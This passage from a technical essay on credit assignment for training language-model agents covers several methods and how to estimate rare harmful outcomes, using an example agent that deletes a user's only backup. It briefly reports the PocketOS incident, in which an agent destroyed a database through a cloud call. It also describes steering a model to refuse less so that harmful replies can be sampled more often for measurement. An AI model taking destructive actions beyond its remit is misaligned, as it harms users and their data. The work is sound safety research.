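The experiments on simple tasks give some support for that accuracy. In a one-dimensional world where an agent must fetch a key and then open a door, the researchers could calculate the true advantages. The method's estimates were as accurate after about 10 episodes as plain averaging of returns was after about 1,000. The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-3B on four tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, with GPT-4o mini as the reflector. Training needed about a tenth as many environment steps as PPO with a model of similar size. After a set amount of training, they switched to training directly on the real rewards,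 so the final success rates do not come from the reflector's advice alone.

Another test replaced the reflector with hand-written feedback on whether the agent should keep or change its action. Training still worked when only 70 per cent of this feedback was correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random feedback. This tolerance for errors would be useful when penalising harm, because a reflector may pick the wrong step as the cause. But the errors in the test were random. If a reflector always picked the last command before the damage, it would repeat the same error, and more episodes would not average it out.

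The method also needs a short list of possible actions, because it computes the probability of each one. BabyAI agents choose from a few moves, such as turning left or picking up an object, but an agent with a command line has no such list. The paper suggests sampling actions instead but leaves this to future work.

### Many wordings for one intent

Free text causes a more general problem for hindsight ratios because an agent can express the same intent in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for who the US president is, which an agent can phrase as a question or as a statement of the information it needs.

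Having many wordings for the same intent would do no damage if h were exact. Suppose that each intent in the three-action example has 1,000 equally likely wordings. Each wording of the delete then has a probability of 0.00005 under the policy and 0.00081 given harm, so the ratio is still 16.1. The ratios become unreliable when a trainer estimates h by counting wordings. Among 50 harmful episodes that pass through this history, about 40 contain a delete, but nearly all of these deletes are worded differently. A wording that occurs once makes up 1/50 = 0.02 of the harmful episodes. This gives a ratio of 0.02/0.00005 = 400 for a delete and 0.02/0.0007 = 29 for a question to the user, although asking is the safest choice. Wordings that do not occur get a ratio of 0. If the trainer counts intents instead, the delete gets (40/50)/0.05 = 16.

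Having a language model score the text avoids counting, but the score still depends on the exact wording. Changing the prompt can make a phrasing slightly less natural without changing the intent. If each of 100 tokens becomes 3 per cent less likely, the whole action becomes 21 times less likely, which is enough to hide a relative risk of 16. Averaging over tokens, as HCAPO and RELACE do, limits this error to 3 per cent but also shrinks the real effect. AgentOPSD adds up the differences over all tokens, which preserves the size of the effect but also lets the noise accumulate.

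Jiang and colleagues avoid the ratio altogether. Their method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), works as follows:

1. A separate encoder model turns each history and action into a list of numbers, which serves as a point in space. Texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. The trainer forms two sets of points, one from all current episodes and one from successful episodes only.
3. It looks for a scoring function that is as high as possible on average over the successful points compared with all points. The scores of two points may not differ by more than the distance between them.
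4. It standardises the scores and combines them with the GRPO advantage, which gets two thirds of the weight.

The largest difference that step 3 can produce is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance one would have to move the points of one set to reproduce the other. The scores are biased, but because they don't involve dividing by small probabilities, their variance cannot exceed D²/4, where D is the greatest distance between two points. The variance of a hindsight ratio has no such limit.

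On seven question-answering benchmarks with a search tool, HPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B to 44.1 per cent, from 39.5 per cent with GRPO. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects, the success rate rose from 87 to 93 per cent. Jiang and colleagues saved the model every 50 training steps and reported the best test result, which tends to inflate the absolute figures. The extra computation took about 0.8 per cent of the training time.

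A variant called offline HPO takes its successful points from a fixed collection of eight correct episodes per task, gathered before training. It did slightly better than ordinary HPO with a 3B model and about as well with a 7B model. It can also assign different credit to different steps when every current episode fails. The 3B model still learned steadily without the GRPO term and ended only slightly worse.

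A fixed collection of harmful episodes would be convenient when harm is rare, because a developer could gather it once, from tests or past incidents, and penalise steps that resemble those episodes. Jiang and colleagues did not try this, and two features of their method would cause difficulties.

The limit on how fast scores may change is meant to give paraphrases similar scores, but it also applies to similar texts with very different effects. On a Unix system, `rm -rf cache/*` empties one folder. With a space before the slash, `rm -rf cache /*` tries to delete everything on the machine. An encoder trained on meaning in ordinary language may give the two commands nearly identical embeddings, and HPO would then have to give them nearly the same score. In a test of three encoders, the rankings of steps agreed to a statistically significant degree, but the paper reports only significance levels,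 not how strong the agreement was. The test also did not examine dangerous near-duplicates.

The other difficulty is that HPO compares histories and actions together. The paper's formula divides a history-action pair's share among successful episodes by its share among all episodes, and this ratio is proportional to the chance of success after that action. With harm as the outcome, the ratio would be proportional to the probability of harm after the action, not to the change in that probability caused by the action. In the disk-space episode, harm is certain once the backup is gone, so the ratio is highest for the closing message. A careful check made in an already dangerous situation would also score badly. The Wasserstein score smooths this ratio over neighbouring points but starts from the same two sets. Comparing actions only at similar histories, as RELACE does, would remove much of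 this effect.

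## Can the ratio be computed from pooled or branched episodes?

HCAPO and RELACE get the hindsight probability of an action from a language model. A trainer can also estimate the hindsight ratio by counting outcomes if enough episodes pass through the same situation. Two methods from autumn 2026 are meant to supply those episodes. GraphHCA merges the episodes of a group wherever they reach the same state. TreeHCA returns to a chosen turn and runs more episodes from there.

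### Merging episodes into a graph

Merging only works if states recur. They do in simulated homes and shops because all episodes in a group start with the same task under identical conditions, as *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* points out. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used this in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* to build GraphGPO, which joins a group's episodes into one graph, with distinct states as nodes and steps as arrows. It scores a step by how close it brings the agent to success along the shortest recorded path. By their count, early in training on ALFWorld, about 22 per cent of the steps in failed episodes made progress towards the goal, and about 65 per cent of the steps in successful episodes did not.

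GraphHCA keeps the graph but replaces the distance with a probability. Zhu and colleagues make two assumptions. The environment is deterministic, so an action at a given state always leads to the same next state s′. The chance of success also depends only on the present state of the environment, and not on how the agent got there or how many steps it has left. The success probability after an action is then the success probability of the next state, and the hindsight ratio becomes

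ρ = P(success|s′) / P(success|s)

The trainer estimates these probabilities as follows:

1. Merge identical states across the group's eight episodes.
2. Set the probability to 1 where an episode succeeded and to 0 where one failed.
3. At every other state, average the probabilities of the next states, weighted by how often the agent went to each, and multiply by 0.95. Repeat until the values stop changing.
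4. Raise every value below 0.01 to 0.01 and take logarithms.
5. Credit each step with the change in the logarithm.
6. Standardise these credits among all steps that leave the same state, and add the result to the GRPO advantage. A step from a state that occurs only once gets no credit of its own.

The factor of 0.95 is there to disfavor detours, since merging discards the number of steps the agent took. It also guarantees that the calculation has exactly one solution when the graph contains loops.

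Suppose the state in a simplified disk-space task is just the folder the agent has open. In four of eight episodes, the agent opens Downloads first. It frees enough space in two of these and runs out of steps in the other two. In the remaining four episodes, it opens Documents first. It runs out of steps there in two, and moves on to Downloads and succeeds in the other two. Each first choice leads to success in two of four episodes, so the two look equally good when judged by their own outcomes.

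In the graph, Downloads has six visits, of which four end in success. This gives

- Downloads: 0.95 × 4/6 = 0.633
- Documents: 0.95 × (1/2 × 0.633 + 1/2 × 0) = 0.301
- start: 0.95 × (1/2 × 0.633 + 1/2 × 0.301) = 0.444

| Step | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Downloads | ln(0.633/0.444) | +0.36 |
| Start to Documents | ln(0.301/0.444) | −0.39 |
| Documents to Downloads | ln(0.633/0.301) | +0.74 |
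| Documents to failure | ln(0.01/0.301) | −3.40 |
| Downloads to success | ln(1/0.633) | +0.46 |
| Downloads to failure | ln(0.01/0.633) | −4.15 |

After standardisation, opening Downloads gets +1 and the other opening gets −1. The GRPO advantage is +1 for the four successes and −1 for the four failures. Adding the two advantages gives opening Downloads +2 in a successful episode and 0 in a failed one, where GRPO alone would have given it −1.

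This result depends on the assumption that history does not matter. Both episodes that reached Downloads through Documents succeeded, but only two of the four that went there directly did. With so few episodes, the difference may be chance. But if the agent learned something useful in Documents, merging hides that effect. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a merged node can combine visits with different histories and numbers of steps left.

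### How well GraphHCA did

Zhu and colleagues tested GraphHCA on ALFWorld and WebShop, both also used to test HCAPO, and on a third benchmark. Each result comes from three runs. The table shows success rates in per cent, and the last two rows are baselines from Tan and colleagues.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.1 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 75.4 |
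| GiGPO | 89.5 | 93.8 | 74.2 | 82.0 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GraphGPO | 91.0 | 94.1 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 96.9 | 81.3 | 82.4 |
| GRPO, in Tan and colleagues | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, in Tan and colleagues | 86.7 | 90.8 | 65.0 | 72.8 |

GraphHCA clearly leads on ALFWorld. On WebShop, it ties with GraphGPO at the smaller size, and its 0.4-point lead at the larger size is well within the variation between runs. The comparison with HCAPO is not fully controlled. In Zhu and colleagues' table, the HCAPO figures match the ones Tan and colleagues published, including the spread between runs, but the GRPO and GiGPO figures differ. GRPO scored 7 to 9 points higher on WebShop in Zhu and colleagues' table than in Tan and colleagues', so part of GraphHCA's lead over HCAPO on WebShop probably comes from the training setup.

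The third benchmark was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. HCAPO's tests did not include it. Sokoban resembles the disk-space problem in one respect: the agent cannot pull a box back out of a corner, so a single push can make the puzzle unsolvable. GraphHCA solved 84.0 per cent of the puzzles, GraphGPO 81.6, GiGPO 79.0 and GRPO 71.1. The graph calculations took 0.062 per cent of the training time.

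An ablation on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model gives better evidence, because it changes only one part of the method. Zhu and colleagues gradually replaced the average in step 3 with the best next state. The success rate fell from 95.7 per cent with the plain average to 95.3 and 91.8 per cent with intermediate settings, and to 90.1 per cent with only the best next state. That last version ranks actions as GraphGPO's shortest path does, and GraphGPO reached 91.0 per cent. How often a state leads to success is therefore more useful for training than whether it can do so quickly.

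The same choice would matter for harm. If danger were measured by the shortest path to harm, a state from which one continuation in a hundred destroyed a backup in two steps would count as more dangerous than a state from which half did so in three.

### A graph of harm

To apply GraphHCA to harm, a developer would set the probability to 1 at harm and 0 at a harmless ending, and treat a rise in its logarithm as blame. Nobody appears to have tested this. Its main advantage would be that harmless episodes also provide information about dangerous steps. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the corresponding problem for success. Under GiGPO, two actions from the same state in failed episodes get identical credit, even if one was useful, because both episodes returned 0. With a harm penalty, the harmless episodes all return 0. GraphHCA can still assign blame to a wildcard delete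 that happened to do no damage, if other episodes reached the same state and ended in harm.

PGPO, the paper's own method, uses the difference between the average returns at two states instead of the difference between logarithms. This suits a safety penalty better because logarithms can give an action's credit the wrong sign, as they do for the read-only check in the three-action example.

The larger obstacle is that real tool episodes seldom return to an identical state. PGPO merges two states only if the agent's current observations match character for character. Directory listings with file sizes and times will rarely match after the first few commands. If no state recurs after the start, every later step gets zero credit of its own and GraphHCA reduces to GRPO. *STAPO* (2026) requires exact matches only for structured observations and uses similarity for free text. This merges more states,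 but some of them may differ in ways that matter for harm.

Even exact matching can merge episodes that should stay separate. At step 6 of the disk-space episode, the agent assumes that a second copy of the backup exists, where another agent might check the cloud account. If both then open the next folder and see the same listing, the graph merges them. From that node on, both have the same estimated harm probability, although only one has checked whether the backup is safe to delete. Without discounting, assuming and checking therefore get the same credit. A graph of environment states cannot assign blame to the assumption, because the assumption changed only the agent's text, not the disk. A graph of full histories could, but full histories almost never recur.

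The formula itself gives wrong ratios when tool replies are random. In the five-move episode from the earlier discussion of harm, the agent requested a file listing, which raised the harm probability from 0.001 to 0.004. When the listing broke off early, the probability rose to 0.08. If 4 per cent of listings break off early, the harm probability after a complete listing is 0.00083. GraphHCA would then give the same request a ratio of 80 after a broken-off listing and 0.83 after a complete one, although the correct ratio is 4.

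These ratios still average 4 over many episodes. But GraphHCA averages their logarithms, and 0.04 × ln 80 + 0.96 × ln 0.83 is almost 0, so a decision that quadruples the risk would on average get no more blame than one that leaves it unchanged. The trainer could avoid this by averaging the harm probabilities over all replies to the same action before taking the logarithm, but only if the group contains the same action at the same state several times.

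The floor of 0.01 also causes a problem because it removes all differences between smaller probabilities. This affects only nearly hopeless states when the outcome is task success, but it can affect most of the episode when the outcome is a rare harm. In the five-move episode, 0.001 and 0.004 both become 0.01, so the agent's first risky decision gets no blame. In the three-action example, asking the user (0.002) and the read-only check (0.004) become indistinguishable. However, the floor happens to correct the sign error for the check, because both safe actions now get less blame than average.

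A developer could lower the floor. In Zhu and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, floors of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ reduced performance by at most 1.6 percentage points. But with a very low floor, a state with no recorded harm would count as almost perfectly safe, even if only three episodes had passed through it. If a group contains no harmful episode, all its states get the same value, so the graph assigns no credit regardless of the floor.

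Discounting also reduces the blame assigned to early causes. Suppose the assumption at step 6 raises the harm probability from 0.02 to 0.10, and all the harm comes at step 38. Discounting reduces these probabilities to 0.0037 and 0.019. The floor then raises the first to 0.01, so a fivefold increase in risk looks like a twofold one. A harm graph doesn't need the discount, because every state in it lies on an episode that ended, and the calculation therefore has a single solution even with loops.

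### Going back to a chosen turn

TreeHCA does not need states to recur, because it creates several continuations from the same history. Mukherjee and colleagues developed it for agents that answer questions with a search tool, where the trainer knows the correct answer. In the main version, training works as follows:

1. Run ten complete episodes for a question.
2. Before and after each turn, measure how likely the model finds the reference answer, as an average log-probability per token. The change is the turn's score.
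3. Pick up to six turns with the lowest scores. A fall of more than 0.14 marks a turn to revisit, and random choices fill any places left over.
4. Return to the history before each chosen turn, sample two new decisions and carry both out.
5. Score both results and select one at random, with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Continue it to the end, and keep the original episode as well.
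6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 once.

In one training tree, for example, the agent had to find which team a basketball player beat to win his first title. Two branches shared their first three searches. One then answered immediately and was wrong, while the other searched once more and found the right team.

Step 5 favours promising branches, so a plain average of the outcomes would make the earlier decisions look better than they are. The correction divides by the probability of selection. Let C₁ to C_N be the sampled candidates, α_i the probability of selecting candidate i, I the candidate selected, and f the value of a candidate, such as its chance of success. Then

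E[ f(C_I) / (N α_I) ] = (1/N) Σᵢ f(Cᵢ)

where the expectation is over the random selection. The weight 1/(N α_I) equals the average score of the candidates divided by the score of the one selected, with scores taken after the exponential. A candidate with a high score gets selected more often but counts for less each time.

Mukherjee and colleagues illustrate this with two branches that the policy takes equally often and that have scores of 1 and 3. The selection probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, and the weights are 2 and 2/3. Suppose that the branches succeed 20 and 60 per cent of the time. The policy's average is 0.40, but the selected branches succeed with probability 1/4 × 0.20 + 3/4 × 0.60 = 0.50. With the weights, the average is

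1/4 × 2 × 0.20 + 3/4 × 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40

Here the scores are proportional to the success rates, so each weighted value is 0.40 whichever branch the trainer selects, which is the ideal case for importance sampling.

### Where TreeHCA departs from the identity

The identity holds for any positive scores, however poor. The algorithm that Mukherjee and colleagues tested does not apply the identity directly. To value a turn, it averages over the branches that remain in the tree, weighting each by the inverse of its score and scaling the weights to add up to 1. These branches include the original one, which the trainer revisited because its score was low and did not select by the rule in step 5.

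If the tree keeps each of the two branches once, the scaled weights are 3/4 and 1/4. The estimated success probability is 3/4 × 0.20 + 1/4 × 0.60 = 0.30, below the true 0.40, which a plain average would have given here. The error would disappear with many independent branches drawn in proportion to the scores. But a tree usually has only a few branches at any point, and the trainer chooses where to add them based on earlier results.

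The score is also only a proxy for the hindsight ratio, because it measures how well the history predicts the reference answer, not the agent's chance of giving that answer. Mukherjee and colleagues say their exact results motivate the algorithm, and they use experiments to judge the practical version.

Those experiments covered seven question-answering sets. With Qwen2.5-3B and a simpler procedure that branches while an episode is still running, TreeHCA answered 44.9 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 44.3 for HCAPO and 43.3 for GiGPO. These figures are averages that give more weight to larger sets. On Bamboogle, a small set, HCAPO scored 64.5 per cent and TreeHCA 32.4. An unweighted average would put HCAPO ahead, by 43.5 to 39.7.

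With the newer Qwen3 models, the closest comparison is AT²PO, a method that branches where the model is least certain. On questions that require several searches, TreeHCA scored 48.5 per cent against AT²PO's 47.6 with the 4B model, and 50.3 against 48.4 with the 8B model. On simpler questions, TreeHCA led by 0.8 points with the 4B model and 2.0 with the 8B model. TreeHCA took 9 to 11 per cent more training time.

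Mukherjee and colleagues also varied the branching rule and the credit rule separately, on the HotpotQA set with the 4B model:

| Where the trainer branches | Credit rule | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low hindsight score | TreeHCA | 51.76 |
| High uncertainty | TreeHCA | 51.17 |
| High uncertainty | AT²PO | 50.78 |
| Low hindsight score | AT²PO | 49.60 |
| Random turns | TreeHCA | 49.02 |
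| No branching | GSPO, a relative of GRPO | 47.46 |

TreeHCA's credit rule adds 2.16 points when the trainer branches at low hindsight scores, but only 0.39 when it branches at uncertain turns. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, and in the main experiment the full method's results on HotpotQA had a standard deviation of 2.30 points between runs. The table is therefore weak evidence that the inverse weights help. Branching has a larger advantage over not branching, at 1.6 to 4.3 points.

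### Branching towards harm

To use TreeHCA for harm, a trainer would revisit turns after which harm became more likely and favour the more dangerous of the new candidates. Scoring the candidates is the first difficulty, because harm has no reference answer. The trainer could measure the probability of a sentence such as "The user's only backup is gone", but the model might react to the sentence as a warning, as it might to HCAPO's prompt. Averaging over tokens would also shrink the differences between candidates. If a delete makes a 12-token sentence 16.1 times as likely, its score after the exponential is only 1.26. Asking the user, which has a true ratio of 0.16, would score 0.86. Given one candidate of each kind, the trainer would select the delete 59 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent using the exact ratios.

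A critic that predicts harm would give a better score. It would also provide the hindsight ratio directly, so branching would mainly serve to check and improve the critic.

The scaled weights cause more trouble as the scores get more accurate. Suppose the tree has one branch where the agent asks the user and one where it runs the delete, with harm probabilities of 0.002 and 0.20. With exact ratios as scores, the delete gets a weight of 1 per cent, although the policy chooses it 5 per cent of the time. The estimated harm probability before the decision is then 0.004, about a third of the true 0.0124. A developer should instead use the exact correction from the identity, which requires storing the scores of all candidates, including the rejected ones.

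Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, choose branches without a score. When an episode reaches a state that a successful episode has already passed through, their method, TriGRPO, inserts the action that the successful episode took there and lets the agent continue. The difference between the two outcomes becomes the credit for the new branch. They prove that such a replacement raises the chance of success by, on average,

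Var[q] / P(success|s)

where q is the success probability after each action and the variance is over the policy's choices.

The formula works for any outcome. In the three-action example, the variance of the harm probabilities is 0.00185. Inserting actions from harmless episodes would lower the harm probability by 0.00185/0.9876 = 0.0019, from 0.0124 to 0.0105. The improvement is small because harmless episodes contain nearly the same mix of actions as the policy's episodes overall. Inserting actions from harmful episodes would raise the probability by 0.00185/0.0124 = 0.149, to 0.162, which would produce many more harmful episodes to compare with harmless ones. TriGRPO also trains the model to imitate the actions it inserts, so a developer would have to remove that part to avoid teaching the agent the dangerous actions.

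On ALFWorld with a 3B model, TriGRPO succeeded in 93.8 per cent of tasks and GRPO in 72.9 per cent. Without the credit from inserted actions, TriGRPO still succeeded in 89.8 per cent, so most of its gain over GRPO did not depend on the hindsight branches. Removing another component, which compares each episode with past results on related tasks, lowered success much more, to 81.9 per cent.

All these methods need an environment the trainer can return to an earlier state. Mukherjee and colleagues' agents only searched Wikipedia, so a second branch could not damage anything. TreeHCA carries out every candidate before selecting one, so on a live system even a rejected delete would remove files. Zhao and colleagues list exact state matching and the need for resets as limitations, and expect difficulties in "irreversible domains".

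A developer who wants to branch towards harm therefore needs a sandbox with a separate copy of the environment for each branch. Copying a disk is routine, but an agent's actions can affect systems beyond its own machine. In the PocketOS incident, the agent deleted the database through a call to the cloud provider, so restoring the agent's machine would not have recovered the data. The sandbox would also have to simulate the provider, and the accuracy of the estimated harm probabilities would be limited by how realistic that simulation was.

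## How many harmful episodes does the estimate need?

Branching from a chosen turn can produce more harmful episodes, but a trainer first needs some harmful episodes to know which turns to choose. An ordinary training run may contain very few. In their ALFWorld and WebShop experiments, Tan and colleagues ran 16 groups of eight episodes per iteration for 150 iterations, or 19,200 episodes in 2,400 groups. The table shows what a run of this size would contain if the harm rate stayed constant.

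| Harm rate | Expected harmful episodes | Groups with at least one | Iterations with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 192 | 7.7% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19 | 0.8% | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.08% | 1.3% |

If 1 in 1,000 episodes is harmful, 99.2 per cent of the groups give GRPO no signal about harm. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 15 per cent chance that the whole run contains no harmful episode.

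Each step gives a model of h one training example. With 40 steps per episode, 19 harmful episodes provide 760 examples of what the agent did before harm, compared with about 767,000 from harmless episodes. The 760 examples carry less information than 760 independent examples would, because they share only 19 outcomes.

### What a handful of harmful episodes can show

Suppose 2 per cent of the episodes in the run, or 384, reach the decision in the three-action example. Harm follows in 1.24 per cent of these, or about five episodes. If the harm rate across the run is 1 in 1,000, these five are about a quarter of all harmful episodes. If four of the five contain the wildcard delete, the estimate of h is 0.80, close to the true value of 0.81.

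But the 95 per cent confidence interval for h runs from 0.28 to 0.995. Dividing by the policy's probability of 0.05 gives a hindsight ratio between 5.7 and 19.9, which looks fairly precise only because the ratio can't exceed 20. The risk of the delete relative to the other two actions has no upper limit. Its estimate is 76, with an interval from 7.5 to about 3,700. These intervals treat the policy's own probability as known. If a trainer had to estimate that probability by counting, the intervals would be even wider, because there would be only about 19 deletes to count.

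Even so, five episodes are enough to show that the delete is dangerous, but detecting smaller risks takes far more data. The next table shows roughly how many harmful episodes are needed to distinguish an action's h from its π four times out of five at the 5 per cent significance level, again assuming that a quarter of all harmful episodes reach the decision.

| Action | Harmful episodes at the decision | Total episodes at 1 in 100 | Total episodes at 1 in 1,000 |
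|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.05, ratio 16.1 | 3 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| π = 0.20, ratio 2 | 40 | 16,000 | 160,000 |
| π = 0.20, ratio 1.5 | 140 | 56,000 | 560,000 |

Finding an action that doubles the risk would take more than eight training runs if 1 in 1,000 episodes is harmful, and more than 80 if 1 in 10,000 is. A developer who tests 40 kinds of decision at the 5 per cent significance level should also expect about two false alarms.

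Starting the model of h from the policy, as Alipov and colleagues did, protects against extreme estimates but also understates real risks. If the policy prior has the same weight as five harmful episodes, the estimate of h for the delete falls from 0.80 to 0.43, and the ratio falls to 8.5, about half its true value.

### Measured rates of harm

The rates above are assumptions. Incident reports such as those on PocketOS cannot replace them with measured rates, because the reports omit the number of sessions that ended well.

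*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often safety-trained models answer harmful requests. The researchers used 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as one for help with a deceptive email to obtain banking details, without any tricks to get past refusals. A second model judged the replies. The researchers compared one reply per request, generated by always picking the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

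| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The percentages are shares of requests, not of replies, so the last column is not a harm rate, but it does show how easily a small sample misses rare harm. Olmo-3-7B never gave a harmful reply to 82 per cent of the requests. For each of those requests, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of harmful replies is below about 3 in 10,000.

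These figures do not transfer directly to the disk-space agent. The benchmark's requests are for harmful help, whereas the user with the full disk makes an innocent request and the agent makes a mistake. The benchmark's models also gave single replies and used no tools. Even within the benchmark, harmless rewordings of a request could change the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. A developer therefore has to measure the rate on their own tasks. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimating a rate of one in a billion with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 10¹¹ ordinary samples. The same calculation for a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 100,000 episodes, or five training runs.

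### Sampling harm more often

Importance sampling reduces this cost by running a *proposal*, a changed version of the policy that causes harm more often, and then correcting for the change. If p(y) is the probability of an episode y under the policy and q(y) its probability under the proposal, the estimated harm rate from N episodes is

(1/N) Σᵢ w(yᵢ) · H(yᵢ), with w(y) = p(y)/q(y)

where H(y) is 1 for a harmful episode and 0 otherwise. The probabilities of the tool replies cancel as long as both versions run in the same environment. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every harmful episode that the policy can.

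In the three-action example, the proposal might raise the probability of the delete from 0.05 to 0.40:

| Action | π | Proposal | Weight | Harmful per 10,000, policy | Harmful per 10,000, proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| Read-only check | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Wildcard delete | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.125 | 100 | 800 |

The weights restore the original total, since 7 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 800 × 0.125 = 124. They matter just as much for h, because they correct the share of harmful episodes that contain the delete from 98 per cent to 81 per cent.

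The proposal yields 6.6 times as many harmful episodes, but it improves the accuracy of the estimated harm rate only as much as running 2.5 times as many ordinary episodes would. Yang and colleagues split the variance of such an estimate into a part due to the event's rarity and a part due to uneven weights. In this example, uneven weights account for about two thirds of the variance, because each harmful episode that contains the question counts 16 times as much as one that contains the delete. Even the best proposal for this single decision would raise the gain only from 2.5 to 2.6.

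The weights get much more uneven as episodes get longer, because an episode's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the proposal makes each of 40 steps 10 per cent less likely than the policy does, the weight is 68. If it makes each of 4,000 tokens 0.1 per cent less likely, the weight is 55.

Angell and colleagues build a proposal from an unsafe version of the language model, which they make by adding a vector to the model's internal activations so that it is less likely to refuse. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they can mix the unsafe model's token probabilities with the original's, or use the unsafe model for only the first part of a reply and let the original finish it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. An agent trainer could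 similarly use the unsafe model for one step and the normal policy for the rest, so that only one step contributes to the weight.

Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to produce the event. They guide the training with a *surrogate*, a score that rises as the event gets closer, and use a penalty to keep the copy close to the original. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the rarest they tested, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy. Individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

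Most of those events were the appearance of a particular token in a text of at most 50 tokens, which made it possible to check the true probabilities and build a good surrogate. Neither paper tested agents with tools. Yang and colleagues also note that training a model to predict a rare event is itself a rare-event problem. This applies equally to a harm critic and to h.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of a proposal model. They regularly move the sampling budget to unfinished texts that seem more likely to lead to the event, judging by the model's internal representations. This resembles TreeHCA's choice of branches, and for an agent it would also require copies of the environment. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly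 edits a text and accepts or rejects each edit. Yang and colleagues tested a method of this type and found that it never reached events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in methods that search for inputs that trigger the event. They often find no trigger for the rarest targets and then return an estimate of zero.

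### Changing the environment

A developer can also leave the policy alone and make the environment more dangerous. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied rare events that occur independently of the agent's actions. They assumed a simulator in which the trainer can change how often the event happens. If its true probability is ε and the simulator uses ε̂, the weights are

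- ε/ε̂ when the event occurs
- (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) when it does not

In the main test, an agent managed a telecommunications network between ten cities, where a link occasionally failed. The algorithm set the simulated failure rate by estimating how much failures contributed to the return. It raised the daily chance of a failure from 0.00896 to 0.155, so a day with a failure got a weight of 0.058 and a day without one got 1.17. The estimated value of the agent's policy converged quickly, whereas ordinary learning was slow and noisy.

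Tool faults suit this method. In the earlier five-move episode, 4 per cent of file listings break off early, and a broken-off listing raises the probability of harm to 0.08. If the developer makes half of the listings break off, harm after the request for a listing becomes ten times as common. The weights are 0.08 for a broken-off listing and 1.92 for a complete one. Unlike the weights for a changed policy, these don't multiply over thousands of tokens, but calculating them requires knowing how often real listings break off. The method cannot make the agent's own mistakes more frequent, because it only covers events that don't depend on the agent's actions.

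A simpler option is to simulate only the hidden condition under which harm can occur. Suppose again that the harm in the three-action example can occur only for the one user in five who has no second copy. If every simulated user lacks a second copy, all three harm probabilities rise fivefold, so the run contains five times as many harmful episodes from this decision. The values of h and the hindsight ratios stay the same, and only the advantages have to be divided by five. This works because the agent cannot tell the two kinds of user apart when it chooses. If the read-only check could reveal whether a second copy exists, the later steps would need separate treatment.

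Giving the agent dangerous tasks more often requires no correction to h, as long as the task is part of the history, because this changes how often each history occurs but not what the agent does in it or what happens next. However, a test that pressures the agent into misbehaviour creates histories that ordinary users may never produce, and the ratios learned from them may not hold elsewhere.

### Learning where weaker agents fail

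Someone still has to choose the dangerous tasks. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict failure from an episode's starting conditions. At the end of training, their simulated humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes, and the training had taken just 300,000 episodes, so they trained the predictor on episodes from earlier stages, when the agent failed more often.

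To estimate the failure rate, they sampled starting conditions in proportion to the square root of the predicted failure probability and corrected for this with importance weights. A task with a predicted probability of 4 per cent is then sampled 20 times as often as an equally common one with 0.01 per cent. Only the ratios between predictions matter, so the predictor can be useful even if it greatly overestimates how often the final agent fails.

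| Episodes needed | Driving, random | Driving, predictor | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate within a factor of three, with 95% confidence | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, the gain is about 3,100-fold for finding a failure but only 34-fold for estimating the failure rate. One bad starting condition is enough to find a failure, whereas estimating the rate requires samples of every kind of failure. Estimating h is more like estimating the failure rate, because the harmful episodes have to include the different ways the agent comes to cause harm.

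The approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. An early version of the disk-space agent may delete files carelessly, while the final version makes a subtle mistake about where the user's backups are. A predictor trained on the early version would then direct the developer to the wrong tasks.

### Reusing old harmful episodes

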